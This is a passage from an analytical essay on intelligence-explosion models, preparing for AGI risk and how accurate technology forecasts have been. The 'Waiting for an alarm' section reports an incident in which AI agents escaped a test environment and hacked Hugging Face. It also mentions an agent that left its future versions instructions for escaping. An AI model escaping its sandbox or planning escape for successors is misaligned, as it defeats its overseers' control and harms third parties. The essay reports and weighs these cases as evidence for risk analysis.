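| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | no finite value |

For p = 0.5 the solution is (1 + 0.05t)². Intelligence keeps rising, but its growth rate falls from 10% a year to 5% by year 20. For p = 1 the solution is e^(0.1t), ordinary exponential growth at a steady 10%. For p = 1.5 it is 1/(1 − 0.05t)². Here the growth rate rises with intelligence, and intelligence passes every finite level before year 20. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real machine to follow this curve all the way up. They expect it to fit only for a while.

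After five years, the fastest path in the table is only 14% above the slowest. Someone with noisy measurements could not tell them apart, which helps explain why people can look at the same history of computing and disagree about whether an explosion is coming. The value of p may also change. Ord points out that if the true curve need not be a simple power, we can never tell from returns over a finite period whether a process would explode.

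The exponent p only renames the disagreement until someone explains what determines it. An explanation came from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the model, the rate of technical progress depends on the number of researchers raised to a power λ, multiplied by the technology's current level A raised to the power 1 − β. If λ is below 1, researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. If β is above 0, ideas get harder to find as the technology advances. Suppose that software does the research, and that doubling its quality doubles the amount of research a fixed stock of computers can do. The number of researchers then grows in proportion to A, so the exponents add up to p = 1 + λ − β.

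So p is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. In 2023 Tom Davidson built a larger model centred on computing power. In 2025 he and Daniel Eth wrote a report for Forethought on the case in which AI has taken over all AI research and only the software improves. They used the ratio r = λ/β, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 but slows down if r is below 1, even when AI does all the research.

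### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he gives five reasons to doubt the growth that others expect to follow.

One of Thorstad's arguments is about the burden of proof. He takes the singularity hypothesis to mean exponential or hyperbolic growth in intelligence that continues until machines are as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, and he thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. In a model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares this to a well-known model from 1960, in which hyperbolic growth would make the world's population infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

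Thorstad is right that a good fit to the past isn't enough, but stronger claims need more evidence than weaker ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, count it as an explosion if AI-driven research makes years' worth of progress in months or less. That requires far less growth than Thorstad's definition, but could still be too fast for a government to react.

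Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, in today's money, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and fewer than one by the 2000s. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. He says automating the researchers wouldn't help, because the difficulty lies in the problem and not in whoever works on it.

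β measures this difficulty, which in the model isn't enough by itself to stop an explosion. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5 (the p = 1.5 column of the table), each time software quality doubles, it takes about 1.4 times as much research to keep progress going at the same percentage rate. But the workforce has doubled too, so progress speeds up. With β = 1.5, it takes 2.8 times as much research, so progress slows. Thorstad is right that even slightly diminishing returns would have a very large effect when compounded over many rounds of self-improvement, but the workforce compounds as well.

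The workforce could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) a day. A model uses around 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day, so this is the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that systems as good as expert researchers will cost no more to run than today's, and it doesn't cover how the 20 million would get the equipment they need.

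Bottlenecks are another of Thorstad's reasons. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the last tenth, the whole process can get at most ten times faster. That is plenty for some purposes, since a year of AI progress at the current pace would then take about five weeks. The limit is higher if extra work on some tasks can make up for a shortage of others. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as a collection of tasks, of which AI can do a share α. With unlimited AI labour, research speeds up by a factor of at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)), where σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. If α is 0.9 and σ is close to 0, the limit is about ten, the same as Thorstad's. With the same α and Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, it is about 370.

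Computing power for experiments may be a more stubborn bottleneck. AI researchers test ideas largely by training models with them, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Millions of new researchers would have to share the same chips. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do. Very small experiments already predict some large-scale results, but some improvements appear only in large models.

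Thorstad's point about physical constraints mostly concerns hardware. Transistors are already only about ten atoms wide, and a new chip plant costs billions of dollars. An explosion driven by software could proceed on existing chips until there were no better algorithms left to find, and neither Thorstad nor his opponents can say how far away that is.

Ord identifies a more important limit in the time each round of improvement takes. The curve for p = 1.5 assumes that machines put every improvement to use instantly. If they can instead improve themselves only once a year, each time by the amount the equation gives for a year at the current level, intelligence is about 53 in year 20, when the smooth curve has already gone to infinity. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the rounds shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period. Training runs can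 take three months or more, and he thinks it very unlikely that anyone can shrink the whole cycle towards zero. He considers it quite plausible that growth would accelerate as machines took over the research, settle into a very fast exponential, and finally level off. This counts against Bostrom's eighteen months to infinity, but is easily compatible with the smaller explosion that Chan and colleagues have in mind.

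Finally, intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the hardware it runs on. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling that found exponential increases in computing power but only linear gains in performance. He adds that if intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022.

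However, whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. Ord explains that chess Elo ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a program whose rating rises linearly is improving exponentially by the more basic measure. Thorstad challenged believers to produce a measure that does grow exponentially. The length of task that AI can complete is now such a measure, and Tadepalli says it has doubled every four to seven months. But Ord thinks even an infinite score on it would show only perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. Thorstad's underlying complaint that nobody has said what quantity "intelligence" is supposed to be still applies.

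### Measuring the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues try to find out whether AI progress has already become self-sustaining, meaning that it would accelerate with no additional people or computers. They multiply three quantities:

- how fast algorithms improve for a given growth in research effort
- how much a more capable model adds to research effort
- how much more capable better algorithms make the next model

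AI progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three quantities is more than 1: the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, the percentage gain in research productivity from each additional point of AI capability, and the number of points added by a 1% gain in efficiency. One analysis puts the first quantity at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year. For the third, it uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests, and estimates that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. On these figures, progress sustains its own acceleration only if each additional point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive.

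To test whether each point raises productivity by 15%, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% a point. To reach 15%, they would have had to become more than nine times as productive, and Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. But 9% is an average over a period that began when coding assistants were of doubtful use, and the researchers expect the latest point to be worth more than the first.

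The result depends heavily on the first of the three quantities, how much more efficient algorithms become each year. Published estimates range from 1.5 times to ten times, partly because researchers count different things. If the true figure is ten, with research effort still tripling, the threshold drops to about 7% a point and Anthropic may already have passed it. If it is 1.5, the threshold is over 40% and nobody is near it.

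Tadepalli, of the research institute GovAI, uses a different model and reaches a similar conclusion about where the uncertainty lies. He objects that earlier models measure all research labour in a single unit, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work each chip does on those tasks. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. He estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52), and an explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. The model leaves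 out the computing power needed for experiments and training, which may be the worst bottleneck.

AI companies publish more striking figures. As Chan and colleagues report them, the AI-written share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, an estimate Anthropic made with the help of its own models. In July, OpenAI said the share of its research computing used for coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

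These figures come from companies with an interest in how people see their products, and they mostly measure how much AI contributes rather than how much it speeds up research. A company can hand over 80% of its coding to AI and speed up only slightly if its researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Anthropic itself reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress, which fits the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues better than it fits the impression the 80% figure gives.

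Chan and colleagues include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They write that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation. They add a projection of what would happen once AI did all the research. Studies of three areas of AI research put r between 1.2 and 1.9, though in two of the three the 90% interval includes values below 1. If r stayed that high and no bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

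That calculation uses an average λ of 1.40, so doubling the number of researchers would multiply the rate of progress by about 2.6. In Jones's model, λ is at most 1 because researchers get in one another's way, and Chan and colleagues list the same effect among the obstacles to an explosion. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping r the same lengthens the time for the tenfold increase only from 17 months to about 23. The bigger problem is that the estimates of r come from years when computing power was growing quickly. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the extra chips, in which case r would be lower in an explosion with a fixed supply of chips.

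### Is a better argument progress?

After sixty years of work on the question, Tadepalli's probability of 49% is more informative than the same figure guessed by someone who knew nothing, because he shows what would change it. Explosions occur in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. He calculates that learning this one rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than learning everything else in the model. The AI companies hold much of the necessary data. Chan and colleagues propose that governments require them to report how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and AI labour, a request too specific to have been drawn up from Good's paragraph.

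Thorstad's objections are part of this improvement. He names particular ways growth could fail, whereas Nordmann just called such machines incredible. Most of these correspond to something in the later models, such as β for ideas that get harder to find or σ for bottlenecks, so people who agree and disagree with him can now want the same measurement. Still, an idea can attract precise objections and remain a fantasy, and the numbers can look more exact than they are. Chan and colleagues call it frustratingly unclear how a single measure of software quality should weigh efficiency against capability. Ord says that models in which A stands for efficiency describe an explosion of labour, and that nobody has yet modelled an explosion of intelligence.

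A better reason to withhold credit from the early writers is that economists might have combined Jones's model with the data on AI without ever reading Good. Jones devised the model to explain economic growth, and the data come from AI systems that nobody had in 1965 or 2010. Ord notes that in 1985 Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI research, had already modelled AI labour that speeds up its own hardware, and that the roboticist Hans Moravec improved on the model in 1999. Early speculation could therefore reach the central idea of the current models decades ahead of time. But Ord also describes this literature as little known, so it can't have helped later researchers much. Good's question did reach them, since recent papers still cite him for it. Chalmers and Yudkowsky made the question sharper, but most of what anyone knows about the answer dates from after the AI systems that supplied the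 data were built.

### Two analyses that are still conditional

Some early analyses have nothing to measure yet, so their value depends on the reasoning alone. The engineer Eric Drexler calls one such method exploratory engineering. The analyst uses established physics to show that a device would work, long before anyone has the tools to build it. Because there is no prototype to test, the analyst chooses designs whose behavior is easy to calculate over ones that would perform best, and leaves wide margins for error. The result is a lower bound on what later engineers could achieve, without a prediction of when they would achieve it.

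Drexler's favourite precedent is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who published the basic equation of rocket flight in 1903. A rocket's gain in speed equals its exhaust speed times ln(m₀/m₁), where m₀ is its mass with propellant and m₁ its mass without. Getting into orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres a second, allowing for gravity and air resistance, and burning hydrogen in oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second. m₀/m₁ must therefore be about 8.5, which means that propellant must make up about 88% of the rocket's mass at launch. One could therefore work out that spaceflight was difficult but possible half a century before anyone did it.

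In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler applied the method to machines that would build things by placing molecules with atomic precision. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, objected in 2001 that the "fingers" of such a machine would be too fat for the space and that atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, and that enzymes already bring molecules together in the right positions. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and so could not make many of the materials Drexler hoped to make. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency such systems would eventually reach, and it recommended experiments.

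Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, but the comparison with rockets makes his case look better than it is. In 1903 people already knew how to make tanks, pumps and nozzles. Calculating that a molecular bearing would turn smoothly does not show how to make one, and a wide margin for error does not help if there is no practical way to build the design. Nobody has built the general-purpose machines he described, although Chan and colleagues still mention atom-by-atom manufacturing as something an intelligence explosion might bring sooner.

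In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson did something similar for a whole society. He supposes that the first machines to match people will be "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains, and that they will be cheap to copy. He then applies ordinary economics. Employers would copy good workers as long as each copy earned more than it cost to run, so the supply of workers would grow until wages fell to about that cost. Employers would mostly want copies of the few hundred most productive people. Humans could not compete for jobs and would live on their investments, while the economy doubled every month or so.

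Hanson describes the ems' cities, friendships and habits in great detail, and critics object that each added claim makes the whole account less likely to be right. Ten independent claims that are each 80% likely have only an 11% chance of all being true. But a reader can accept the argument about wages and still reject the one about friendships. The blogger Scott Alexander raised a more serious problem. He doubted that ems would stay recognisably human under competition fierce enough to drive wages to subsistence, since their owners could profit by editing out whatever did not help them work. Hanson answers that brains are too tangled for anyone to edit much at first. His account depends on this, because most of what he says about the ems comes from what economists and psychologists know about people.

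Ems now look unlikely to come first, because language models are doing a growing share of AI research and nobody has emulated a human brain. If so, nobody will ever find out whether Hanson was right about their cities. But his argument about wages needs only workers that are cheap to copy and as good as people, so it applies just as well to the 20 million automated researchers that Chan and colleagues think one company could run.

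## The case for preparing even when forecasts are weak

Someone can accept that nobody knows when or whether superhuman machines will arrive and still think it sensible to start work on their dangers. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), including the proposal to do nothing because AGI is too distant to deserve attention. Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, and the psychologist Steven Pinker both thought AGI was remote. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called worrying about it an "imprudent pastime" that distracts people from nearer threats, which is close to Nordmann's argument about scarce ethical concern. The American judge Richard Posner thought that dedicated efforts could wait but that people should gather information in the meantime.

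Sotala and Yampolskiy allow that doing nothing could be reasonable if AGI were extremely unlikely in the near term, if it were too early for any proposal to reduce the risk, or if the proposals were too expensive. They compare the likelihood of AGI with that of an asteroid impact. Even at a high estimate of one civilisation-threatening impact every 100,000 years, the chance is only about 0.1% a century, yet most people agree that preventing impacts is worth studying. Sotala and Yampolskiy think AGI is considerably more likely than that to arrive within a century.

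The comparison is inexact, because the impact is itself the catastrophe and the arrival of AGI is not. If AGI had a 50% chance of arriving this century, it would be the greater risk if its arrival had more than a 1 in 500 chance of leading to catastrophe. That is a low threshold, but nobody can measure whether the actual chance is above it. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude only that the topic is "at the very least worth studying".

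It is harder to say whether early work can help. Some people argue that later work will be more effective because researchers can fit it to AGI as it develops. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that nobody knows which sciences a safe AGI will need, or how much progress it will need in each. Getting machines to learn human values might take work by economists, mathematicians and philosophers, and some of that work would have to be finished well before anyone builds AGI. MIRI has looked for historical cases in which people prepared this far ahead.

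### The dilemma of control

This problem is an example of the Collingridge dilemma. By the time people know what harm a technology does, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow". When cars were new, a city could have planned its streets around other transport, but its suburbs, shops and jobs depended on cars by the time it understood what they did to air and traffic.

Collingridge did not put his faith in better forecasts, although people often cite his dilemma as a reason to look further ahead. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) explains that he wanted people to choose technologies whose faults they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. That meant keeping several options open and preferring many small units to a few huge ones. Without predicting any particular accident, one could know that nuclear power did badly by this standard,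 because the plants were large and expensive, took years to build and needed specialised infrastructure.

This is a good argument for early work, and it doesn't rely on prediction, but it is awkward to apply to a singularity. Collingridge's remedy works only if people have time to notice a mistake, and in a fast intelligence explosion the machines might redesign themselves several times before anyone noticed. He also held that people should avoid decisions they can't take in small steps. For superintelligence, that would mean not building it, or building it slowly enough to stop. This is a drastic conclusion, and it still depends on a forecast that the explosion would be fast.

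*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) points out that the dilemma also rests on assumptions about who has the power to steer a technology. Control isn't necessarily greatest at the beginning. A government that took Good's paper seriously in 1965 could have paid for research, but most of what it might now want to control, such as AI companies and training runs, didn't exist yet.

### Waiting for an alarm

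In 2017 Yudkowsky argued against waiting to act until AGI is closer, because there would never be an agreed signal that the time had come. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire while smoke filled the room. Three-quarters of the students who were alone did something about the smoke. When students sat in groups of three, five of the eight groups did nothing, even after the smoke made them cough. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% did something about it.

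Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so people try to look calm while they check how the others are reacting. Smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, which is often false. But everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky predicted that AGI would have no such alarm. Whatever a machine achieves, critics can say that the task turned out to be easier than it looked, as they did with chess. Experts who say AGI is far away mostly mean that they don't know how to build it with their present tools. As he had told Aaronson, that is no guide to how long it will take. At one conference he asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive feat they were confident AI would not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that AI would not reach 80% on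 a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, on which the best systems scored 50 to 60%. Within months a new system scored about 70%, though none had reached 80% when Yudkowsky wrote.

The argument works against people who are waiting for an undisputed sign before they prepare. It doesn't show that the danger is real. There is no undisputed warning sign for an alien invasion either, and few people take that as a reason to prepare for one. The argument also matters less to people who don't need everyone to agree before they act. A government, for example, can decide in advance which result would make it act, though Yudkowsky said nobody had yet proposed a convincing result to use.

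The nearest thing to an alarm came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz subtitled *AI #179 Part 2* "Hearing The Fire Alarm". Some security experts had thought governments would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", and Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, asked whether this was it. It was also the kind of sign that, as Aaronson recalls, sceptics had once said people would see first.

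But within two days of the disclosure, Willison (2026) linked to a commentary whose title asked whether this was the first runaway AI agent or "a very bad marketing stunt". Jake Williams, a security researcher quoted by Kahn and Forlini, strongly suspected an ordinary failure of controls in OpenAI's laboratory. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) cites a letter from state attorneys general about earlier "red flags" at OpenAI, including an agent that had left its future versions instructions for escaping. So far Yudkowsky's prediction has held up well. The incident showed that a company can lose control of the agents it already has, but it gave little evidence about whether AGI is two years away or thirty.

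Yudkowsky's stronger claim, which he called the law of continued failure, looks less secure. It holds that institutions that ignore early signs will not start behaving sensibly after a later one. The Trump administration took office intending to dismantle AI regulation. In April 2026, the hacking skill of Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed security officials. In June, before the Hugging Face attack, the president issued an order inviting companies to let the government test new models for 30 days before release, and his administration briefly imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models. The order ruled out mandatory licensing, so Yudkowsky would hardly call this response adequate. But officials did change course while people still disputed the evidence. It may have helped that the danger was hacking, which they already understood.

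### How good a forecast does preparation need?

Since the lack of an alarm isn't evidence of danger, anyone who wants to prepare needs some idea of how likely the danger is. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and preparation that takes 1 unit would cut its chance by a tenth. If the chance is 2%, preparation lowers it to 1.8% and the expected loss falls from 20 units to 18, a benefit of 2 units. If the chance is 0.5%, the expected loss falls from 5 units to 4.5, and the benefit of 0.5 units is less than the 1 unit the preparation takes. Choosing correctly therefore requires a forecast precise enough to distinguish a 2% chance from a 0.5% chance.

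In general, preparation is worthwhile if p × r × L is greater than its cost, where p is the chance of the catastrophe, r is the fraction by which preparation cuts that chance, and L is the loss. In the example, the break-even chance is 1%. If the loss were 10,000 units, it would be 0.1%, which is why people who expect an enormous loss can accept a vague forecast. But r matters just as much as p, and people who argue about the probability of disaster seldom say what r is. If preparation cuts the chance by a hundredth instead of a tenth, the break-even chance rises tenfold, back to 1%.

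Someone who can't tell whether the risk is 2% or 0.5% can still average the two. With equal weight on each, the chance is 1.25% and preparing is the better bet. However, Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6% but warns that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Suppose someone gives 90% weight to a risk of 0.1% and 10% weight to a risk of 10%. The average is 1.09%, so preparing immediately has a net expected gain of 0.09 units. Finding out which figure was right first, and preparing only if it was 10%, would raise the net expected gain to 0.9 units, ten times as much.

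This example illustrates Posner's advice with numbers. Waiting would be better even if late preparation worked only a fifth as well as early preparation, provided that the truth became known in time. If waiting brought no new knowledge, it would only make the preparation less effective. Collingridge thought people would learn more over time but have less control. Yudkowsky thought they would learn very little about how close AGI was, and if he is right, the case for Posner's advice is much weaker.

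### Are the probabilities fit for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not use such probabilities at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say a forecaster can base a probability on past cases, a theory or personal judgement, and that none of these works for human extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but forecasters have no such series of past cases for AI. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal remarks that extrapolating from the few deaths AI has caused so far would measure the risk from current AI, not from the future systems that people worry about.

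The remaining option is judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the median among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasting, was 0.38%. With a break-even chance of 1%, a government would prepare if it relied on the experts' estimate but not if it relied on the superforecasters'.

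Track records can't show who is right. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance and a forecaster says 1%, the forecast is ten thousand times too high but adds only about 0.0001 to the expected Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a forecaster who always knows the true probability with one who is identical except that they never give a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

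Narayanan and Kapoor also raise the political objection that a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, and a guess expressed as a percentage does not provide one. The problem is worse if extinction counts as an almost infinite loss, because then any probability above zero justifies almost any restriction. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes it rational to believe.

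*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, points out that calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, only a vaguer one. It adds that probabilities show how people would change their minds. In its example, a sceptic puts the risk at one in a million and the chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%. If the attack happens, the sceptic raises the risk to one in a thousand, which the reply calls a tenfold increase. The increase is actually a thousandfold, which is inconsistent with the sceptic's earlier estimates, because an event with a 1% chance can raise another probability at most a hundredfold. The error doesn't undermine the point about changing one's mind, but it somewhat supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that people handle very small probabilities badly.

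Aryeh Englander raised a stronger objection in a comment under the essay. If nobody can estimate the risk, he asked, how can Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase it? Their essay puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a fair rule for deciding whether to ban something, but it isn't evidence about what a ban would do. The rule also gives little reason to oppose research grants, which restrict nobody. A government has to choose a budget for AI safety research, and zero makes sense only if the risk is low or the research is useless.

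### Narrow and broad measures

Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose policies that help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible. They make this argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which makes a biological attack harder whether or not the attacker uses AI. Rewarding people who report software flaws, and helping hospitals and power grids fix them, also protects against human hackers. Restricting who can have advanced AI, by contrast, relies on a single barrier. They think it would gain a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones.

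Suppose the preparation in the earlier example is a narrow measure, which helps only against an AI catastrophe. A broad measure also costs 1 unit but cuts the chance of that catastrophe by only a fiftieth. It cuts the chance of a man-made epidemic unconnected with AI by the same fraction. If that epidemic has a 50% chance of happening and would cost 100 units, the expected benefit from reducing its chance is 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1 unit, which alone covers the cost of the measure.

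| Chance of AI catastrophe | Net gain from narrow measure | Net gain from broad measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5% | −0.5 | 0.1 |

The broad measure is worth adopting at either probability, so a government can adopt it without first deciding which probability is right. But if the chance is 2%, a government that adopts only the broad measure gains less than half of what it could have.

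Philosophers of technology face a similar choice. Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, distinguishes a "generic" approach, which considers only issues that would arise in nearly any use of a technology, from one that forecasts particular devices. Radioactive waste is an example of a generic issue, because people knew early on that nuclear energy would produce it however engineers developed the technology. Brey considers the generic approach more reliable but prefers forecasting because the generic approach misses too many issues.

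Broad measures can win support from people who disagree about the future. *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a tool people can control without technical breakthroughs, but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct. Governments still neglect such measures. Kapoor and Narayanan blame this partly on the need for many agencies and legislators to cooperate, whereas a president can act alone to restrict a few companies.

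Broad measures barely touch some dangers. Screening DNA orders, for example, would do little about a machine that was cleverer than its operators and had many other ways to act. Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's own proposals, as Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises them, assume that AI stays under human control. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* denies that anyone can count on this without also getting the AI's goals right. Research on getting those goals right is a narrow measure, and its value depends heavily on the forecast.

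Broad measures also depend least on early speculation. A government could have funded DNA screening or better software security even if no one had written about a singularity, but it would then have had much less reason to fund research on the goals of superhuman machines.

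## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

Several people have collected old forecasts and counted how many came true, to test the complaint that futurists are mostly wrong. The hit rates they found range from 3% to 86%. Some forecasters are better than others, but much of the spread comes from differences in what the graders counted as a prediction and what they counted as a success.

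### Forecasts for 2000 and 2020

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright (2002) had eight experts grade each forecast from 1 to 5. Forecasts that had come true got a 1 if they were remarkable and a 2 if they were good. A 3 meant the forecast might still come true, a 4 that it was wrong, and a 5 that the judge found it baffling. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower. About 45% met this standard, according to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016).

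This rule is strict. If five of the eight judges gave a forecast a 2 and the other three gave it a 3, the average would be about 2.4 and the forecast would fail, even though most judges thought it had come true. The best grades went to cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. The worst went to human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining, and inexpensive missile defence.

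Getting 45 out of 100 right over 33 years may be respectable, but Kahn and Wiener expected to do far better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser rejects the kinder reading that they only meant most of the items had a good chance, because they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations on which they would bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the items on the main list were likelier than that. If they gave all 100 a 90% chance, their Brier score was 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every item a 50% chance.

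Fye and colleagues (2013) found that forecasts were much less accurate when they reached further ahead, as one would expect. Kott and Perconti (2018) summarise their results in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. Each forecast named a year for an event and succeeded if it was off by no more than 30% of its horizon, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late. About 38 to 39% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, compared with 14% of those for eleven years or more, even though the longer forecasts had more leeway. Fye and colleagues left out forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers, so their study doesn't cover any as long as Good's.

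Kott and Perconti, the chief scientist and the director of the US Army Research Laboratory, studied longer-range forecasts and got a very different result. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a novel, and had ten senior Army scientists grade them from 0 to 1. The average grade was 0.76.

The two studies differ mainly in what they count as success, because Kott and Perconti measured whether forecasters know what engineers will be able to build, while Fye and colleagues measured whether forecasters know when. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if, by 2020, anyone in any developed country had fully tested a working system, put it on sale or used it even experimentally. A weapon forecast in 1996 for 2020 that arrived in 2005 was therefore a complete success. It would have failed under Fye and colleagues' rule, which allowed an error of 30% of the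 forecast's length. For a 24-year forecast that is about seven years, so the weapon would have had to arrive between 2013 and 2027.

The figure of 0.76 is probably too high, even as a measure of what engineers can build. Kott and Perconti had discarded statements that were too vague to grade. Their graders worked for an army that develops such technologies, and one of the five sources was the Army's own planning project, so some of the forecasts were close to being plans. They also scored only the technologies that forecasters had named, so missing an important weapon altogether did not lower the score. Kott and Perconti call this the study's more profound limitation.

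In other ways they were harsh. If a source said a technology was possible if some research succeeded, they rewrote this as a flat claim that it would exist. They also included forecasters who contradicted one another. One forecast is that aircraft will carry lasers that can destroy other aircraft, and another is that no ground or air platform will have laser weapons. Two forecasts about electromagnetic guns conflict in a similar way. Both pairs are among the nine forecasts about weapons for visible targets, so at least two of the nine had to be wrong. That category had the lowest average, 0.50.

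Forecasts about information technology were the most accurate in both Albright's study and Kott and Perconti's. Albright's judges found about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications correct, and less than about half in every other field. Kott and Perconti's average accuracy scores were 0.87 for sensing, command systems and electronic warfare, and 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. Albright suggested that forecasts about computing did better because forecasters in 1967 could already see computers getting steadily better and cheaper.

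### Is the record "fine"?

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how accurately people predict the distant future when they think about it reasonably carefully but aren't famous for being right. He asked the research firm Arb to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because he vaguely remembered them being called the "Big Three" of science fiction. Arb searched only their nonfiction, covering about a third of it in 475 files of essays, books and interviews. It graded each prediction as right, wrong or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on).

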